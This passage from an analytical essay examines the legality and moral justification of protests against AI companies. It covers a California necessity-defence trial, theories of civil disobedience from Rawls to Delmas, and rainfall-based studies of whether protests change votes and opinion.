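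The third element compares the danger a defendant creates with the danger she avoids. It also looks easy to meet, since a padlock on a closed office is trivial next to human extinction. The District Attorney said that the protesters had endangered public safety, and a chained door could be dangerous if anyone inside needed to get out. But if the chain did nothing to reduce the risk from AI, the defendant avoided no danger that could outweigh any she created.

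Russell's testimony helps most with the fifth. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, he described how difficult it is to guarantee that future advanced systems will be safe and argued that developers should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. A juror who believed him could conclude that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. Stop AI can also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%. But a reasonable person would also have to think that chaining the door was necessary, and that doesn't follow from agreeing with Russell about the danger, since many people who share his fears have never chained a door.

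The first two elements are the hardest. The harm is significant, but the defence also requires an emergency, and the Judicial Council's notes describe the threatened harm as "in the immediate future". The California Supreme Court likewise required "the imminence of greater harm" in *People v. Trujeque* (2015), as quoted by Alexi, a legal research service. Nothing in the reports of the trial suggests that OpenAI was about to do anything irreversible that Saturday. Even Kaufmyn's own estimate put extinction one to three years away. Russell's evidence doesn't show that the harm was imminent, because it concerned systems that nobody had built yet.

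Stop AI replies that if an AI system could escape human control at some unknown moment, the last chance to prevent the harm might come long before the harm itself. Reichstadter has written that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which people can act. I find this reasonable as an account of risk but unworkable as a legal test, since it would excuse a blockade on any day for as long as the uncertainty lasted. California courts have been flexible about emergencies. One let a homeless man ask a jury to excuse him for sleeping in a public park although his poverty was nothing new, but his need to sleep that night was immediate.

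The prosecution could argue that Kaufmyn had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the pavement, petitions, lobbying and elections. A defendant can answer that there was no time to go to the authorities or that doing so would have been futile, a rule that the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3* repeats from an earlier case. Kaufmyn could say that standing on a pavement would never stop OpenAI, but the chain didn't stop it either. If she wanted to alert the public, she had legal ways to do that, even if they attracted fewer cameras. Only a government could stop the development of AI, and Kaufmyn seems to agree. After her sentencing she said that Stop AI was turning towards San Francisco's City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

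The federal appeals court for the western states went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It ruled out the necessity defense for all "indirect" civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the law or policy they are protesting, because they can always petition Congress. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but a blockader who breaks trespass law to protest against AI would be engaging in indirect civil disobedience as the court defined it.

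A second San Francisco trial that summer suggests that even a threat much more immediate than the one Stop AI sees in superintelligence may not be enough to put a necessity defense before a jury. Seven people had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for hours in April 2024. People were dying in Gaza that week, and Israel was considering an invasion of Rafah, where a million displaced Palestinians were sheltering. The protesters' lawyers argued that the blockade was necessary to save lives and that their clients had already tried marching and calling their representatives. Judge Teresa Caffese declined to instruct the jury on necessity, according to KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Gaza Protesters* (2026).

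The jurors still seem to have had some sympathy. They convicted the seven of several misdemeanours, including false imprisonment, but could not agree on a felony conspiracy charge. All but one leaned towards acquitting them of trespass with intent to interfere with a business, an offence Kaufmyn's jury convicted her of. KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) reported that prosecutors decided against a retrial and that some of the protesters went to jail. Blockaders in San Francisco can't be sure what a jury will do, but they would be unwise to plan on an acquittal.

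### The tactics compared

A protest tactic can seem extreme and still be legal. Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic lasted 30 days, until, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Trazzi ended his hunger strike in London after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Neither the US nor the UK makes it a crime to refuse food on a public pavement. But refusing to leave a room can be an offence. Chapman, a journalist in northern California, covered the conviction of a woman who had refused to leave a county board meeting, in a dispute unrelated to AI.

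Property damage has no comparable protection in either country. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a man suspected of attacking Altman's home had also tried to shatter the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

| Tactic | United States, with California's state law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
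| Marches | Lawful on public streets; a city may require a permit | Lawful; organisers normally give six days' notice, and police may impose conditions |
| Petitions | Lawful; the First Amendment expressly protects petitions to the government | Lawful |
| Hunger strikes | Lawful on a public pavement; trespass if the striker refuses to leave private land | Lawful in public places; a landowner can have the striker removed |
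| Interrupted meetings | Heckling may be lawful; disrupting a meeting or refusing to leave can be a misdemeanour | Organisers can eject people; trespassing to disrupt the event can be aggravated trespass |
| Blockades | Usually unlawful, as trespass, obstruction or unlawful assembly; necessity rarely succeeds | Usually unlawful; *Ziegler* may excuse a short, peaceful road blockade, but locking on is a separate offence |
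| Property damage | Unlawful; serious damage can be a felony | Unlawful; *Ziegler* does not protect people who cause significant damage |

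## When protest against AI development is justified

A protester can be convicted of a crime without having done anything morally wrong. Rosa Parks broke a city ordinance when she kept her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955, and few people now think she was wrong to do so. Whether someone who blockades an AI laboratory is similarly justified is a question of moral legitimacy.

Lawful protest needs little defence in a democracy. People who march past OpenAI's office are trying to persuade their fellow citizens, who can ignore them or march for faster AI development. Lawful tactics that apply pressure are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines coercion as interfering with someone's choices to make them act as they otherwise wouldn't, and notes that boycotts can qualify because they cost a business money. Gandhi thought hunger strikes were coercive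 and even violent, but he accepted fasts that exert only moral pressure. Trazzi's fast outside DeepMind was closer to the kind Gandhi accepted, because it could work only by appealing to Hassabis's conscience.

Legality is also a poor guide to harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may hurt people more than minor vandalism. Similarly, a long, lawful nurses' strike against AI could do more harm than illegally padlocking an office that is closed for the weekend.

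### Rawls's conditions

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of justified disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in sections reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He holds that civil disobedience must be public and non-violent, though both requirements are disputed. He also accepts indirect disobedience, such as trespass. This is the only kind open to AI protesters, because no law orders them to train a model.

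The account covers only a "nearly just" society, meaning a democracy that is well ordered for the most part but still commits some serious injustices. People there normally have a duty to obey laws they voted against. Rawls sets three conditions for breaking them:

- The protest is against a substantial and clear injustice, above all a violation of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote.
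- Protesters have already made normal political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
- They show restraint. If many groups have equally good grounds for disobedience, they should coordinate so that together they don't undermine respect for the law.

Rawls treats these conditions as presumptions and expects exceptions. He adds that protesters should consider the harm to innocent third parties. He also says they should act openly and accept the legal consequences, which helps convince the majority that they are sincere.

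Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI in February 2025 largely meets the standards of conduct for civil disobedience. The protesters acted openly and admitted what they had done. One of them, Kaufmyn, contested the charges, which Rawls allows, but served her sentence. Few outsiders suffered because the offices were closed. The blockade also meets the requirement of restraint, because too few people blockade AI companies to threaten the legal order.

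Their purpose is harder to fit to Rawls's account. He thinks of civil disobedience as a form of speech, which may warn people but "is not itself a threat". He contrasts it with militant action, in which people who have given up on the majority's sense of justice use disruption to force a change. Stop AI's claim that a small group could stop AGI with barricades describes militant action, while its organiser's hope of drawing public attention is closer to civil disobedience. The necessity defence made the fit worse, because Kaufmyn had to argue in court that the blockade was needed to prevent a harm, rather than that it was an appeal to the public, as Rawls's account requires.

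Rawls requires that normal appeals to the majority have failed, but not that protesters have exhausted every legal means, since they can always send another petition. It is enough that the majority has proved "immovable or apathetic". In February 2025 PauseAI was less than two years old and its protests were still tiny, so the majority had barely heard its appeal and can hardly have rejected it. The case is stronger in late 2026, after larger marches and Trump's call for the companies to police themselves. But legislators are not ignoring campaigners entirely, since a senator has visited MIRI and there is a bill in Congress for campaigners to support. Safety campaigners can answer that they have less time than other movements, because a later government can repeal an unjust law but can't reverse an extinction. Rawls does waive the condition in extreme cases, but his example is a legislature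 that bans a defenceless minority's religion, where people are already suffering and the harm is not just predicted.

Rawls's requirement that the injustice be clear is the hardest for protest against AI to meet. When a state denies a minority the vote, anyone can see the wrong without studying its effects. Judging whether a tax law is fair, by contrast, takes theory, statistics and "plain hunch", so reasonable people disagree, and Rawls would normally leave the matter to ordinary politics. The risk of extinction from AI looks much more like the tax law, because judging it depends on forecasts about systems that nobody has built, and nobody has yet lost a liberty to them. The ethics camp can point to harms that have already happened, but when a company scrapes an illustrator's work, the dispute is about property and income, which Rawls would probably also leave to legislatures and courts.

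Rawls also imagines a minority appealing to a majority that treats it unjustly. If the safety camp is right, though, superintelligence would kill the majority too, so the protesters are mostly telling voters that they have misjudged their own safety. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar difficulty about people who broke the law in the 1980s to protest American nuclear missiles in Europe. He thought they were disputing whether a policy was wise, which he considered a much weaker ground for disobedience than a violation of rights.

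Campaigners can reasonably reply that exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them before any harm occurs. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. On this view, the injustice is already happening. But we accept some imposed risks, such as airlines flying over houses, so the reply works only if the risk from AI is too large to impose, and that depends on the disputed forecasts. Children and foreigners have a better claim to be victims of injustice, because they can't vote for the politicians who could stop American companies. However, Rawls limited his conditions to injustices within a single society.

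The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks the line between justice and policy is arbitrary and would let people disobey the law for the common good, for instance over climate policy. Preventing extinction would then easily qualify, but so would opposing any policy that a sincere minority considers disastrous. A protester could also reject Rawls's limits by denying that the United States is nearly just, but she would still need another justification for the blockade.

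### Disobedience that reopens a question

In *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), Daniel Markovits, a law professor at Yale, accepts that deploying the missiles was probably within a democratic government's authority, but still defends people who broke the law to protest against the deployment.

Markovits thinks a vote binds the people who lost it because they took part in the decision and can regard it as partly their own. Counting preferences isn't enough for this, so citizens and their representatives have to argue and compromise. But the institutions that make them argue and compromise also make decisions hard to revisit. He compares this to a person who plans to eat out and stops thinking about the cost until she sees how luxurious the dining room is. Plans are useful because we don't keep reopening them, but sometimes we need a prompt to reconsider.

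A democracy can be stuck with a policy that its citizens never properly considered, or haven't considered since circumstances changed. Organised interests can also cause this by blocking debate. Markovits calls this a democratic deficit. Lawful protest can't always correct it, and disobedience may prompt citizens to give the policy proper consideration.

In his account, a deficit typically arises when an option has significant public support but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it and lawful protest makes no difference. Losing a vote is not a deficit, and neither is failing to get your way when most people agree with you. Protesters facing a deficit may use some coercion to make society reconsider, but they may not dictate the answer. Their justification ends once the country takes up the question, even if it reaffirms the policy.

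Markovits's view of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament shows what he counts as success. In the early 1960s its leaders rejected disobedience as undemocratic because most people disagreed with them. Markovits thinks they were mistaken, since the public had never really debated nuclear policy. In the 1980s the campaign endorsed disobedience. The Labour Party fought the 1983 election on unilateral disarmament and lost badly, and the nuclear missiles arrived anyway. But the campaign had forced the government to defend its policy in public, which Markovits considers an achievement. Few AI protesters would celebrate forcing a public defence of AI development if the development still went ahead.

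Markovits's theory is the best available version of the protesters' claim that nobody consented to the AI build-out. The sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" suggests a reasonable demand, that a decision this large should go through institutions that citizens control. Companies have built frontier AI largely under laws on contracts, copyright and planning that legislators passed with other things in mind. Markovits similarly says that a policy can evolve by slow stages without anyone deciding afresh. It would be less reasonable to demand that each person agree before anyone exposes them to a risk. That would also rule out motorways, and it might rule out a pause in AI development, since a cancer patient hoping for a new drug might not consent to one.

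It is less clear whether there is still a deficit. The question was closer to being off the agenda in 2023 than in late 2026, when the press covers small marches, unions back a national walkout and the president has announced a position. But politicians can argue about AI for years without considering whether to halt training. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, for example, is about assessing the danger. Markovits's argument therefore gives some support to a brief, disruptive protest demanding a proper debate on a pause, but none to a blockade that continues until the company gives up.

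Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies fits Markovits's theory well, because an assembly might decide in favour of AI. But it also raises a consent problem, because the government would have to carry out decisions made by people voters never elected. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban fits the theory badly. If Congress debated a pause for a month and voted against it, Markovits would have the protesters return to lawful persuasion. A protester who expects AI to kill her children probably wouldn't do so, which suggests that consent is secondary to her argument about the danger.

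Markovits also thinks the case for disobedience is stronger where laws are hard to change, as in the United States, than in Britain. By that reasoning, blocking the entrance to an AI company's office is easier to justify in San Francisco than in London. But a Dutch member of PauseAI was never a part-author of American policy, so it is hard to see how her protest could restore her authorship. At best, Americans might break the law on her behalf, as some did in the 1980s when they illegally sheltered asylum-seekers from Central America.

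### Where Brownlee and Delmas disagree

The philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas, who co-wrote the 2021 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on civil disobedience, both think Rawls's limits are too tight, but they loosen them in different ways.

Brownlee starts from sincerity, arguing in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people with a sincere moral conviction live by it, apply it to everyone, don't evade the consequences and are willing to explain it to others (cited in Law and Religion Forum, *Brownlee, Conscience and Conviction*, 2012). Delmas observes in *False Convictions and True Conscience* (2015) that people usually show more deference to conscientious objectors, who seem less strategic than protesters. Brownlee argues that protesters deserve more deference because they try to communicate their convictions, which private objectors need not do.

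The moral right that Brownlee defends doesn't depend on the protester being correct. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Conscience and Conviction* says that she is as keen to protect neo-Nazis as human rights activists, provided that they keep within certain limits. A member of Stop AI could thus have a right to break the law in protest even if AI turns out to be harmless. That right protects the member from interference but doesn't make the blockade a good idea. Philosophers dispute how far this protection extends. *In Defense of Penalizing (but not Punishing) Civil Disobedience* (2018) bases the right on political participation and argues, against Brownlee, that the state may penalise but not punish people who exercise it. Kaufmyn's fines fit the idea of a penalty more easily than her week in jail does.

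Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist injustice. According to Northeastern University's summary of the book, covert, evasive and even violent lawbreaking can sometimes be justified, though principle alone is not enough to justify it. One of her examples, described in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is the people who secretly helped slaves escape to free states or Canada. Their aim was to get the slaves out, whether or not they persuaded anyone.

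Brownlee and Delmas disagree most clearly about coercion. Brownlee holds that people engaged in civil disobedience may only try to persuade, while Delmas defends some lawbreaking that prevents harm directly. They also disagree about secrecy. Brownlee counts a covert act as civil disobedience if the person later takes responsibility, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. Delmas calls covert acts uncivil, but treats whether they are justified as a separate question. If saboteurs secretly disabled a data centre to delay a training run, Brownlee could not defend it as civil disobedience, but Delmas could not rule it out merely because it was secret and coercive.

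Delmas's view gives AI campaigners less support than it seems to. Each escaped slave who reached Canada was free whatever happened elsewhere, but a saboteur who delays one AI company saves nobody if a rival trains the same model. According to a Rutgers University review of *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas also never makes clear how the reasons for obeying the law produce duties to resist. This gap matters for AI because a duty to rescue people is most convincing when the danger is plain and the rescue is likely to work.

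### Objections and replies

Critics of civil disobedience call it a kind of political "blackmail", in which a minority that has lost the argument imposes its view on everyone else. AI blockaders are a tiny minority even among campaigners. Rawls would reply that they are appealing to the majority, which still decides, and Markovits would reply that the majority may never have considered the question. Both replies work for a symbolic blockade, but the objection grows stronger as the tactic becomes more effective. If Stop AI could close every laboratory with blockades, a few dozen people would be setting national policy. Campaigners can also say that the companies' executives are an even smaller minority, which is a good reason to regulate the executives but doesn't give the blockaders a mandate. The objection doesn't apply to marches, which compel nobody, but it partly applies to a boycott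 or strike big enough to hurt a company.

Experts also disagree about the risk. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 20%, while other researchers dismiss the possibility. Campaigners rightly answer that a company that keeps training models is also acting on a disputed view, and that a modest chance of irreversible disaster can justify caution. This argument supports government caution better than it supports illegal protest, because a protester who breaks the law must also trust her own judgment enough to break rules that others follow. Rawls thinks each citizen must make that decision and answer for it, but he expects her to reason from principles the public shares, and a personal estimate of extinction risk is not such a principle. Lawful protest requires only a reasonable worry, though protesters still mislead people if they present a disputed figure as settled.

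Rawls wrote about changing government policy, but other philosophers also accept protests against private institutions such as banks, health insurers and private universities, and the civil rights movement held sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters. A blockade of OpenAI fits this precedent less well, because a lunch counter could end the injustice on its own premises by serving everyone, while OpenAI cannot impose a pause on the whole industry. It could make the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race asked for in July, so that demand suits a protest at a company better than a demand for a ban does. The choice of target also matters for a lawful picket, though a bad choice there wastes the protesters' time without wronging anyone.

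The objection that stopping AI would lead to deaths is about the protesters' goal, so it applies to a petition as much as to a blockade. Suppose a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a million people. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the pause would on average save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 8,000. Someone who believes Hinton's figure will easily accept a reduction that large, but it is impossible if the whole risk is only one in a million. The calculation assumes a pause reduces the danger, which it may not do if less careful developers carry on. MIRI's proposal would reduce the loss by keeping today's applications available. Stop AI's permanent ban is harder to defend, because people would forgo the benefits of more capable systems indefinitely.

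Funding raises a different kind of doubt. Pull the Plug's anonymous funder works in the AI industry, and technology insiders have long funded warnings about AI. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, signed its March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and announced his own AI company that July. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. A donor with a stake in one laboratory could gain from a campaign that slows its rivals, and could steer protesters away from that laboratory. These interests don't affect whether the warnings are true.

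Rawls says that self-interest alone can't justify civil disobedience, but mixed motives don't disqualify anyone. The unions behind the October walkout, for example, have an obvious interest in their members' jobs. The public needs to be able to see such interests and take them into account. An AI company employee who funds protests against her employer may have a good reason to stay anonymous, since she could lose her job, but the group could still say which company she works for and whether she has any say over the group's targets. The objection to hidden interests applies to lawful campaigning as much as to blockades, and it is especially awkward for Pull the Plug, which complains that unaccountable people in the AI industry are making decisions for everyone else.

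## Whether protest changes public opinion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the share of American voters who thought AI was likely to hurt the economy rose from 37% to 46%. Public Citizen lists these Data for Progress polls, among many others, in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*. In March, Stop the AI Race held its first march in San Francisco. Although concern about AI and the number of protests both rose, the march can't have caused a change that came before it. The growing concern may have brought people to the march instead.

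People tend to protest where and when support for their cause is already growing, so a correlation between protest and opinion doesn't show which caused which. Most evidence on protest has this problem. Comparing places doesn't help much, because places with larger protests often differ in other ways too. Daniel Hungerman, an economist who studied the first Earth Day in 1970, told an American Economic Association podcast that one might expect a big celebration in Boulder, Colorado, and a smaller one in Gary, Indiana, but that it would be a mistake to attribute every later difference between the two cities to Earth Day.

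### How rain can stand in for an experiment

The ideal test would be to hold protests in towns chosen at random. Nobody can do this, but rain has a similar effect because it keeps people at home whatever the local politics. A study that uses a chance event in place of random assignment is called a natural experiment.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied the idea to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in 542 counties. The method has five steps:

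1. They counted a county as rainy if it had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day. This gave them 588 rainy counties and 2,170 dry ones.
2. They used weather records to compare counties with a similar chance of rain in April, so that they weren't just comparing damp regions with deserts. They also adjusted for population, income, race and past votes.
3. They measured how much the rain reduced attendance. On average 0.16% of the population protested, and rain lowered this by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
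4. They compared votes in the House of Representatives election of November 2010. The share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 points lower in the rainy counties.
5. They divided the effect on votes by the effect on attendance. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives about 12.7, and their own calculation, which doesn't round the figures first, gives 12.59. Each extra protester was therefore worth about 12.59 extra Republican votes.

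The division is valid only if rain affected votes solely by changing the number of protesters. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may have had other effects. A rally may inspire its attendees less when it rains, and reporters may be less likely to cover it. The estimate also applies only to protesters whom rain would keep at home. If these are moderates with many undecided friends, they may influence more votes than committed protesters who come in any weather.

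The result could also be a coincidence. A storm covers many neighbouring counties at once, so the 2,758 counties aren't independent experiments, and a single band of rain might happen to fall on places that were already drifting towards the Democrats. Researchers check for this with placebo tests, in which they look for an effect where there can't be one. Madestam and colleagues found that rain in April 2009 didn't predict the results of the 2008 election, which it can't have affected. They also repeated the analysis with rain on dates when there were no rallies. None of those dates between 1980 and 2008 produced a cumulative effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies.

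### Four movements

Madestam and colleagues also used a survey of about 1,140 people from October 2010, a year and a half after the rallies, which measures opinion more directly than votes do. People in districts that had stayed dry for the rallies were 5.7 percentage points more likely to strongly support the Tea Party (12% of the whole sample did) and 6.5 points more likely to think Americans had less freedom than in 2008. This suggests the rallies changed some minds. But they had no clear effect on the number of Democratic votes, so they probably brought out Republican voters more than they converted Democrats.

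Madestam and colleagues conclude that the Tea Party rallies had a lasting effect because people met there, formed local groups and went on to persuade their neighbours. Counties with dry rallies had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers the following year than counties where it rained, and about twice the turnout at that year's rallies. Newspapers in rainy areas also ran about 20% to 25% fewer articles on the Tea Party in the week of the original rallies, but that gap soon closed and reopened only around a few later events.

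The Women's March of January 2017 drew about three million people. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, found that larger marches raised turnout at the 2018 House election and increased support for women and people from ethnic minorities. They used weather to estimate these effects, but rain alone didn't predict attendance, so they had a machine-learning procedure choose the kinds of weather that best predicted it. The method is reasonable, but a procedure that searches through many kinds of weather is more likely to pick one that matches attendance by accident.

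Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* compared places by their distance from a march and found a more mixed result. The protests led more conservative women to stand in Republican primaries, but this didn't produce election wins. Democratic women ran and won whether or not there was a march nearby. The two studies can both be right, because a candidate can gain votes and still lose. Moresi's result also points to a weakness in all this research. If a march inspires people across the country through television, places near and far from it change together, and comparing them will miss the effect.

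The longest-lasting effect on opinion comes from Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, found that where the weather was unusually bad on 22 April 1970, support for the environment was weaker 10 to 20 years later, particularly among people who were school-aged in 1970. Babies born in those places in the following decades also had a higher risk of congenital abnormalities, as one would expect if weaker support had led to more pollution. The placebo tests are convincing, since rain on other days predicted nothing comparable. The pollution evidence is weaker, because only one of the five pollutants examined, carbon monoxide, showed a clear change. Earth Day was as much a celebration as a protest, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a march against an industry.

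Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, used rain to study the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The Democratic vote share in that year's presidential election was 1.2 to 1.8 points higher in counties with protests than in similar counties without them, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* reports that the protests first set off a brief conservative backlash.

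But this study failed its placebo tests. Klein Teeselink and Melios repeated the analysis for nine other fortnights and found a statistically significant effect in six, when chance alone should produce one about once in twenty tries. Rain in the fortnight beginning on 29 April, before Floyd was killed, predicted the vote almost as well as rain during the protests. They answer that weather persists, so a county with a wet June has often had a wet spring too. That may be true, but it doesn't make the method reliable, because places that were wet all spring may differ from dry places in other ways that affect how people vote. They also compared how counties' votes changed over time, without using rain, but this brings back the original problem that people may have protested where voters were already moving towards the Democrats.

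### Pooling the results

The researcher Michael Dickens reviewed these studies to find out whether protests work. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. He still applied strict tests, and judged that the Black Lives Matter study did not establish causation. He treated violent protest separately because it seems to lose votes.

He could estimate how much each extra protester adds to a side's share of the vote from only two of the studies he trusted, on the Tea Party and the Women's March. His average is about 12 points of vote share for each additional 1% of the population that protests. In a county of 100,000 people, 1,000 extra protesters would raise their side's share by 12 points, for example from 50% to 62%. Few protests are that big. At the Tea Party's average turnout of 0.16%, or 160 protesters in that county, the gain would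 be about two points.

This 12 is easy to confuse with the Tea Party's 12.59, which is a number of votes per protester. The Tea Party figure that belongs in Dickens's average is 18.8 points of vote share. According to Dickens, Larreboure and González confused the two measures when they called their own estimate of 12.95 points of vote share remarkably similar to the Tea Party's 12.59.

Two studies are also very few, and others may have gone unpublished because they found no effect. To allow for this, Dickens added a hypothetical study for each real one, equally precise but with an effect of zero. The average fell to 6.4, with a p-value of 0.11. This means that if protest had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this strong about 11% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The evidence is therefore fragile, since two unpublished studies like these would be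 enough to make the result inconclusive. The 6.4 is not a better estimate of what protest achieves, because adding two zeros to two positive numbers was bound to roughly halve the average.

Dickens still gives a 90% chance that protests work "in certain contexts". That qualification makes the claim modest, because a single successful protest movement would make it true.

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, reviewed a wider range of studies in 2022. It had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects. It had medium confidence that they can shift voting by 2% to 5%, move public opinion by up to 10%, and change what the media and the public talk about. It had low confidence that they can influence policy or policymakers' beliefs, or change opinion in the long term. The low rating on policy matters most for AI campaigners,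 who mainly want governments to act.

The lab concentrated on unusually influential protest movements with at least 1,000 active participants, so its ratings describe what protest movements can do rather than what a typical protest does. One of its researchers has said that there are almost no studies of small protests.

### What 300 marchers are worth

About 300 people marched past AI offices in London in February 2026. If each of them had produced 12.59 votes, as each Tea Party protester did, the march would have produced about 3,800 votes.

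Even for the Tea Party, this figure is very uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 4 to 21 votes per protester, which would mean 1,300 to 6,300 votes for the London march. Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide, which is only about seven votes per protester, or some 2,200 for a march of 300.

There are stronger reasons not to apply the number to AI protests at all. Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans, who were on the ballot almost everywhere. Neither major party in Britain or the United States is campaigning to halt frontier model training, so it is unclear whom the 3,800 people would vote for.

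The number is also an average from a national event, so each protester at a small, isolated one may not have as much effect. The Tea Party held rallies in more than 500 counties on one day, during a financial crisis, and they drew national attention. If their effect came from the local groups that people formed afterwards, as Madestam and colleagues believe, then a march whose participants never meet again should have much less effect, however large it is.

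The public's familiarity with an issue also matters. Americans in 2009 already had opinions about taxes and Barack Obama, and the Tea Party rallies gave people who shared the protesters' views a reason to vote. Few people have an opinion on whether governments should cap the computing power used to train AI. They may be easier to persuade, since they have no settled view to give up. None of the rainfall studies tested this, because millions of people already supported the causes they covered. Researchers cannot yet use the same method on AI protests, because there have been only a few marches in a few cities, which leaves too few wet and dry places to compare.

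### Agreement or salience

Campaigners who want to change opinions on AI should first ask which opinions need changing. Most Americans already say they want AI development to slow down. These are some of the results on Public Citizen's list:

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute | 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development |
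| September 2025 | Gallup | 80% of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security, even if development slowed |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe |
| December 2025 | Fox News | 80% of voters favoured a careful approach |
| March 2026 | Ipsos | 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down |

The list needs some caution, partly because Public Citizen is a partner in the campaign behind the October walkout and the Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The condition "until it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with because it doesn't mention what people would give up. In the Ipsos poll, 76% also said that people need to keep up with the advance of AI, so at least four in ten must have agreed with both statements. A voter who wants AI to slow down might still oppose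 a particular treaty.

Even allowing for all this, a lack of public agreement doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The earliest poll in the table dates from three months after PauseAI was founded, when its protests were tiny, so protest can hardly have created the majority that poll found. And if about two-thirds of people already want a slowdown, protest has fewer people left to persuade.

AI may not be a salient issue for voters. Someone can tell a pollster that AI should slow down and then vote on rent or hospitals. No poll on Public Citizen's list measures how people rank AI against such issues. The closest is a January 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 76% of voters said they would prefer a local candidate who supported regulating AI. But the question brought up AI for them, and an election has dozens of other issues. The 2026 polls therefore show broad agreement but don't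 establish how much people care.

People's actions are better evidence than their stated opinions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had not been shown any political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject, but when given a link, only about 3% signed, or about one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Having to open another website and sign in public probably put off some of the others, as it would with a petition on any subject, but going on a march takes far more effort than following a link.

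Battiston and colleagues also tested political messages by showing some people a made-up statement from a politician about AI and the economy that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that, overall, politicising AI changed what people wanted but made them less ready to act. This should worry campaigners who expect that persuading people will bring them out to protest. However, the statements were about jobs and wages rather than extinction, and the survey predated most protests against AI.

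AI may matter more to people now. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,055 British adults in June 2026 for *AI: the growing UK pushback* and reported that attitudes to AI had become more negative over three years. They also reported that people were choosing to limit their use of AI, especially Generation Z, who are nonetheless among its most regular users. Limiting use of a convenient tool is a stronger sign of concern than a survey answer, though this private decision puts no pressure on politicians.

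If AI's low salience is a bigger obstacle than lack of public support, protest may help more by making people think about AI often than by changing their minds. This partly suits small groups, because a hunger strike or a march can make the news without persuading anyone. But the Tea Party's extra press coverage mostly disappeared after the week of the rallies. Campaigners who want voters to have AI in mind at an election would need to keep giving reporters something new, or build local groups that don't depend on press coverage.

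### Which danger to talk about

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Social Change Lab describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who join a campaign. In March 2026, the lab tested which AI harms make people want to act by randomly assigning 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measuring their willingness to act. It had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

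Extinction was reportedly the harm that mobilised people least, scoring 14 out of 100, compared with 38 for damage to human relationships, 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harm. The scale is probably relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so extinction's score doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act to prevent it. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is many times the 3% in Battiston and colleagues' survey, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

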